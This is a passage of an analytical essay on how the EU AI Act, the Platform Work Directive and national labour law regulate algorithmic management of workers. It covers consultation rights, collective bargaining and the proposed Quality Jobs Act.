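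Job applicants are in a better position, although they do not yet work for the employer either. Article 88 of the GDPR explicitly covers recruitment, so national rules on applicants' data have a second legal basis. Some rules also help applicants by giving rights to the existing staff's representatives. Spain's rule does this because it covers algorithms that affect access to employment.

The phrase "use of AI systems by employers" also limits what national rules can cover. Germany may forbid an employer to activate the individual scores in a monitoring product. It is much less likely to be able to forbid companies to sell any product that has them, because that would regulate how providers build and market software. Similarly, the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 lets states protect workers who use machines, as long as this does not require changes to the machines.

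Rules for employers will be hard to separate from rules for providers in some cases. A Spanish employer must disclose the parameters of a system that it may have licensed from an American company, and it can disclose only what the provider is willing to reveal. Spain can penalise the employer for not knowing the parameters, but a Spanish law requiring the provider to disclose how the software works would be harder to defend under Article 2(11). A company that builds its own system is both provider and employer, so a rule on how it may design that system could count as either kind.

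Labour lawyers also have a reason to distrust clauses of this type. The EU's 1996 directive on posted workers, whom employers send temporarily to another member state, set minimum standards and provided that these did not prevent terms "more favourable to workers". In the *Laval* case of 2007, Swedish unions had blockaded a Latvian builder to make it sign a Swedish collective agreement. The Court of Justice held that the clause did not allow the host country to demand more than the directive's minimum, which in effect became a maximum. *Laval* gives grounds for De Stefano and Aloisi's concern, although Article 2(11) is harder to interpret so narrowly, because it names the member states and expressly lets them introduce new laws.

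### Whether there was anything to override

Rodríguez Cardo, in his April 2025 article *El Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*, doubts that the Act could displace labour law at all. He sees it as a product-safety law about the relationship between the maker of a system and the company that uses it. An airline pilot must be able to understand the aircraft, he argues, but the airline need not consult its staff about the technical specifications of the planes it buys. In his view, the Act likewise contains no rules on algorithmic management and does not limit the employer's power to direct work. He therefore finds Article 2(11) puzzling, since the Act sets hardly any working conditions for national law to improve on. The only duty he identifies as "perhaps" strictly a labour-law one is the employer's duty to tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using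 it. He considers this duty much weaker than the Spanish rule.

Article 114(2) partly supports his view. If the EU may not use Article 114 to harmonise employees' rights, a law based on that article should not be able to cap them, and Article 2(11) merely confirms this. Parliament took much the same position in its 2023 recital. But the exclusion protects less than it appears to, because it limits only what the EU may set out to regulate. A law about products can still affect workplaces incidentally. In the motorcycle case, for example, Italy had to justify its ban even though the case did not concern motorcyclists' rights.

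Rodríguez Cardo also understates what the Act requires of employers. The emotion-recognition ban and the duties on human oversight and suspension all apply to them. A state could strengthen each of these, for example by extending the ban to software that infers mood from e-mails. Article 2(11) is useful because without it, an employer or a software company could argue that the EU had already decided how far the ban should go.

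If Aloisi is broadly right that the Act barely touches the employment relationship, it can do little to limit stronger national rules, but it can also do little to protect workers itself. Article 2(11) lets German works councils keep their say over AI at work and Spanish ones keep their right to be told an algorithm's parameters. In member states without such rules, Article 2(11) gives workers nothing until the national parliament or the unions act.

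## Collective bargaining and the case for a separate law on AI at work

Where national law gives worker representatives no say over workplace software, the AI Act adds only a duty to inform them. Under Article 26(7), before an employer starts using a high-risk system at the workplace, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such duty. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to make employers consult representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement", but the negotiators dropped that requirement from the final text.

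### Informing, consulting and agreeing

A 2002 EU directive distinguishes between informing workers' representatives, which means giving them data so that they can examine a matter, and consulting them, which means exchanging views with them. National laws such as Germany's go further when they require the employer to get the representatives' agreement.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that times its cashiers and gives the fastest ones the best shifts. If the chain only has to inform the workers' representatives, it can announce in May that the software starts in June. If it has to consult them, it must meet them, hear their opinion and give a reasoned reply, but can then go ahead over their objections. If it needs their agreement, it can't use the software until they sign or, in Germany, until a conciliation committee decides.

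Article 26(7) requires only the announcement. It sets no notice period and does not oblige the chain to disclose how the software weighs speed against errors or what managers will do with the scores. In the April 2026 policy paper *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, De Stefano calls the right "weakly or vaguely formulated".

That is a fair description of the wording, but other EU law fills part of the gap. The 2002 directive requires employers to consult on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. Each member state applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, so a supermarket chain would probably have to consult anyway. Article 26(7) adds most for workers in small firms and those without representatives, who are the least able to act on the information.

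### Why Aloisi wants collective rights

Before the Act was final, Aloisi had already argued at length that individual rights are not enough. He did so in *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, an article he finished in 2022 and published in a labour-law journal in 2024. The article is mainly about data protection and equality law, so it supports the general case for collective rights but does not assess Article 26(7).

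Aloisi's main reason is that data are relational, meaning that data about one worker also reveal things about others. If most of the chain's cashiers let it record their scanning speed, the chain can work out a normal pace and hold everyone else to it. This also limits what a worker can learn from her own data. A cashier who uses the GDPR to obtain her score may find it is 62, but without her colleagues' scores she can't tell whether 62 is low or whether part-timers generally do worse. Representatives can collect and compare the scores.

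Sometimes the people affected do not know there is anything to contest. Aloisi gives the example of software that decides who sees a job advertisement. People it leaves out never hear of the job, and candidates can rarely get information about the whole group of applicants.

He also argues that software spreads mistakes further than managers do, because it can process a huge number of cases at once. Aloisi objects to the common reply that human managers are biased too. He says it compares the best that software might one day do with the worst that people do now, and that the law has long experience of correcting people. His objection works against general claims that algorithms are fairer, but it is weaker against a particular tool that an employer has tested and found less biased than its own managers.

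Aloisi describes worker involvement as a "force multiplier" for data protection and equality law, and gives it three roles:

- negotiating whether the employer adopts a tool and how it develops the tool;
- sharing knowledge, so that workers can establish facts and bring lawsuits;
- helping to design the company's practices, so that they suit the workers.

An Italian case shows how unions can help in litigation. Deliveroo ranked its riders by reliability and let the highest-ranked book shifts first. A rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead lost points whatever the reason, even if he was on strike. Three unions sued, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna held that the ranking was indirectly discriminatory and awarded them €50,000. A rider suing alone could have pointed to the fall in his own ranking, but he would have found it much harder to show how the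 rule affected strikers as a group.

In *De-gigging the labour market*, Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek (2022) report a suggestion, made during the preparatory work on platform regulation, that delivery companies could program their algorithms to allow for the time riders spend waiting for meals or at red lights. This would reduce the safety risks. Co-design could help here because riders know from experience about delays that a programmer may not think of.

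In a 2026 paper, De Stefano adds that algorithmic systems increasingly determine pay, shifts and discipline, which unions have always bargained over. He argues that employers still make these decisions, through technology, and that unions that stop negotiating over them strip collective bargaining of its substance. He also finds it paradoxical that many European countries require employers to consult or reach agreement before installing cameras, yet employers often introduce more intrusive software without equivalent safeguards. This paradox exists in some countries but is much weaker in Germany, where the courts apply the same codetermination right to cameras and software.

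Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite some evidence in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that involving workers need not make the technology less useful. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms is a small sample, and German employers are used to dealing with works councils. The finding also concerns consultation, while Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems.

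### What platform workers already have

The Platform Work Directive contains much of what Aloisi wants, but only for platform workers. In *From general to context specific data protection for workers*, Aloisi, Joppe and Abraha describe it as a targeted refinement of the GDPR that addresses some of its ambiguities and loopholes. They argue that general data protection law is poorly suited to employment, where employers have more power and information than workers.

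The Directive is also stricter than the AI Act on most of the points where the two overlap.

| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Automated monitoring and decision-making, with or without AI | AI systems only |
| Banned uses of data | Processing data on emotional state or private conversations; collecting data off duty; predicting union activity; inferring health, beliefs or union membership | Inferring emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons; inferring beliefs or union membership from biometric data |
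| Human involvement | A person must take any decision to suspend or terminate an account or contract | A person must oversee a high-risk system |
| Contesting a decision | Right to an explanation and to human review, with a reply within two weeks | Right to an explanation |
| Representatives | Information and consultation, with help from an expert | Information |

If a delivery platform closes a courier's account, it must give her written reasons and have a person review the decision on request. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. By contrast, if a supermarket chain dismisses a cashier because of a low score, the AI Act lets her ask for an explanation but doesn't entitle her to a review. The GDPR gives her a right to human intervention, but mainly against decisions that software makes alone, and the chain may argue that a manager made this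 one.

The Directive also has limits. It lets self-employed couriers contest automated decisions, but requires consultation only with the representatives of platform workers who have an employment relationship. A platform must pay for the representatives' expert only if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

Aloisi, Joppe and Abraha find that the Directive and the Act overlap and sometimes conflict. The two laws could conflict over emotion recognition, for example. The Act's exception for safety might let a ride-hailing company use a camera that detects anger in a driver's face, but the Directive bars platforms from processing data on emotional state and has no such exception. The company would have to follow the Directive, because the Act leaves it intact. The Act itself settles the overlap on explanations. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already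 provide one, so a courier would rely on the Directive.

De Stefano proposes to extend the Directive's influence by using it to interpret the GDPR, which requires employers to process data fairly and proportionately without specifying what that means. He argues that a practice which is disproportionate under the Directive cannot plausibly be proportionate under the GDPR. On that reading, the ban on predicting whether couriers will unionise would in effect protect supermarket cashiers too. The argument is attractive in principle, since such predictions are no less harmful in a supermarket. But an employer could reply that legislators chose to limit these bans to platforms, and a court might agree. Aloisi, Joppe and Abraha see the Directive's narrow scope as a reason for new legislation. They call for a framework specific to employment that combines data protection principles with labour law,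 much as Aloisi and De Stefano's 2023 article called for a dedicated instrument.

Even platform workers do not all have these rights in practice. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws a day before the deadline.

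### How many workers a wider law would cover

Simet and Bacciarelli say that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Algorithmic management affects many more. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek quote a 2021 Commission estimate that between 72 and 101 million people, roughly a third to a half of everyone in work, were exposed to it "at least to some extent, in at least one area of work organisation".

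The definition is broad enough to include both a warehouse worker whom software times all day and an office worker whose only contact with such a system is an automated rota. The estimate therefore measures how far these tools have spread, but gives little indication of how many people they harm. It is still hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement in the same document that algorithmic management was a "quasi-specific" challenge of platform work that did not arise to the same extent in wider employment.

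Aloisi and De Stefano cite a newer survey of companies, a Eurobarometer from October 2026, in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps (somewhat larger companies) said they used AI or algorithmic management. The 42% includes uses of AI unrelated to managing staff, but 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications.

### The dispute over a new law

In December 2025 the European Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose legislation on algorithmic management across the economy. The Commission can refuse, but it must give reasons. ETUC (2026), which had wanted a directive since 2022, repeated the call for binding legislation in its January reply to a Commission consultation. When the Commission opened a second round in July, ETUC complained that the proposals were not ambitious enough and that non-legislative measures would not bring the necessary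 change, in a statement published by industriAll Europe.

The consultation concerns a planned Quality Jobs Act and covers five areas, one of which is algorithmic management and AI at work (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The others are health and safety, subcontracting, just transitions, and enforcement together with the role of the social partners, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Pape was unsure whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five. The Commission had also not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

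The Commission had still not published its proposal on 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters. EFBWW, the European federation of construction and woodworking unions, organised the rally with two other federations, and their demands concerned subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections. Politicians will have to divide their attention between such issues and algorithmic management. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, but this would only start the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years from proposal to adoption, and member states then had two years to apply it. At that pace, cashiers would get equivalent rights in late 2031.

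Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to set minimum standards across sectors and technologies. It would entitle workers to know which systems their employer uses and what data and criteria shape important decisions. Employers would have to assess the risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems and give workers access to independent human review. They would remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplied the software. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, because data protection law was not designed to address either.

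The German employers' confederation, BDA, replies that existing law is enough and that much algorithmic management involves no AI. The second point is correct. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, cites an OECD survey that found most algorithmic management tools are not AI. For example, a program that sends a warning after every third late arrival follows a rule that a person wrote, so it falls outside the Act.

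But this point weakens the claim that existing law is enough, as far as that claim relies on the AI Act. If most of the software is not AI, the Act does not regulate it, and workers depend on the GDPR and on national labour law, which varies widely. The employers' argument works better as a warning against overreach. A law that covered every automated rota could require small firms to assess software that nobody objects to, and the 72 to 101 million figure would include many such cases. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the heavier duties to software used for monitoring, pay, discipline and dismissal.

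The survey that Stan reports also gives the employers some support. In it, 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law. Other differences between the two economies may contribute, but if she is right, Europe's existing rules already restrain employers a good deal. The AI Act can't be responsible, because its high-risk duties do not apply yet. Data protection and national labour law, including dismissal rules and codetermination, are likelier explanations, which is consistent with Aloisi's view that such law matters more than product safety.

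The two sides had much the same argument before the Platform Work Directive. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek recount that platforms and employers' organisations said existing law already guaranteed understandable algorithms, human oversight and redress. Unions answered that the GDPR was too general and that the draft AI Act did not fit employment. The Commission concluded that existing law left platform workers under-protected, and the legislators acted on that conclusion. The precedent helps the unions, but platform workers had a stronger case than most employees because many lacked the protections of an employment contract.

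A law under the EU's social policy powers would automatically meet one of De Stefano and Aloisi's 2021 complaints, because the Treaty obliges the Commission to consult unions and employers twice before proposing such a law. It did not have to do this for the AI Act. Their demand for bargaining is harder to meet. The EU can pass rules on working conditions, and on informing and consulting workers, by qualified majority in the Council. Rules on codetermination need the agreement of all 27 governments, and these powers do not cover pay or the right to strike. A Quality Jobs Act could therefore fairly easily give a cashier's representatives the right to a proper consultation, but a single government could stop it from giving them a veto.
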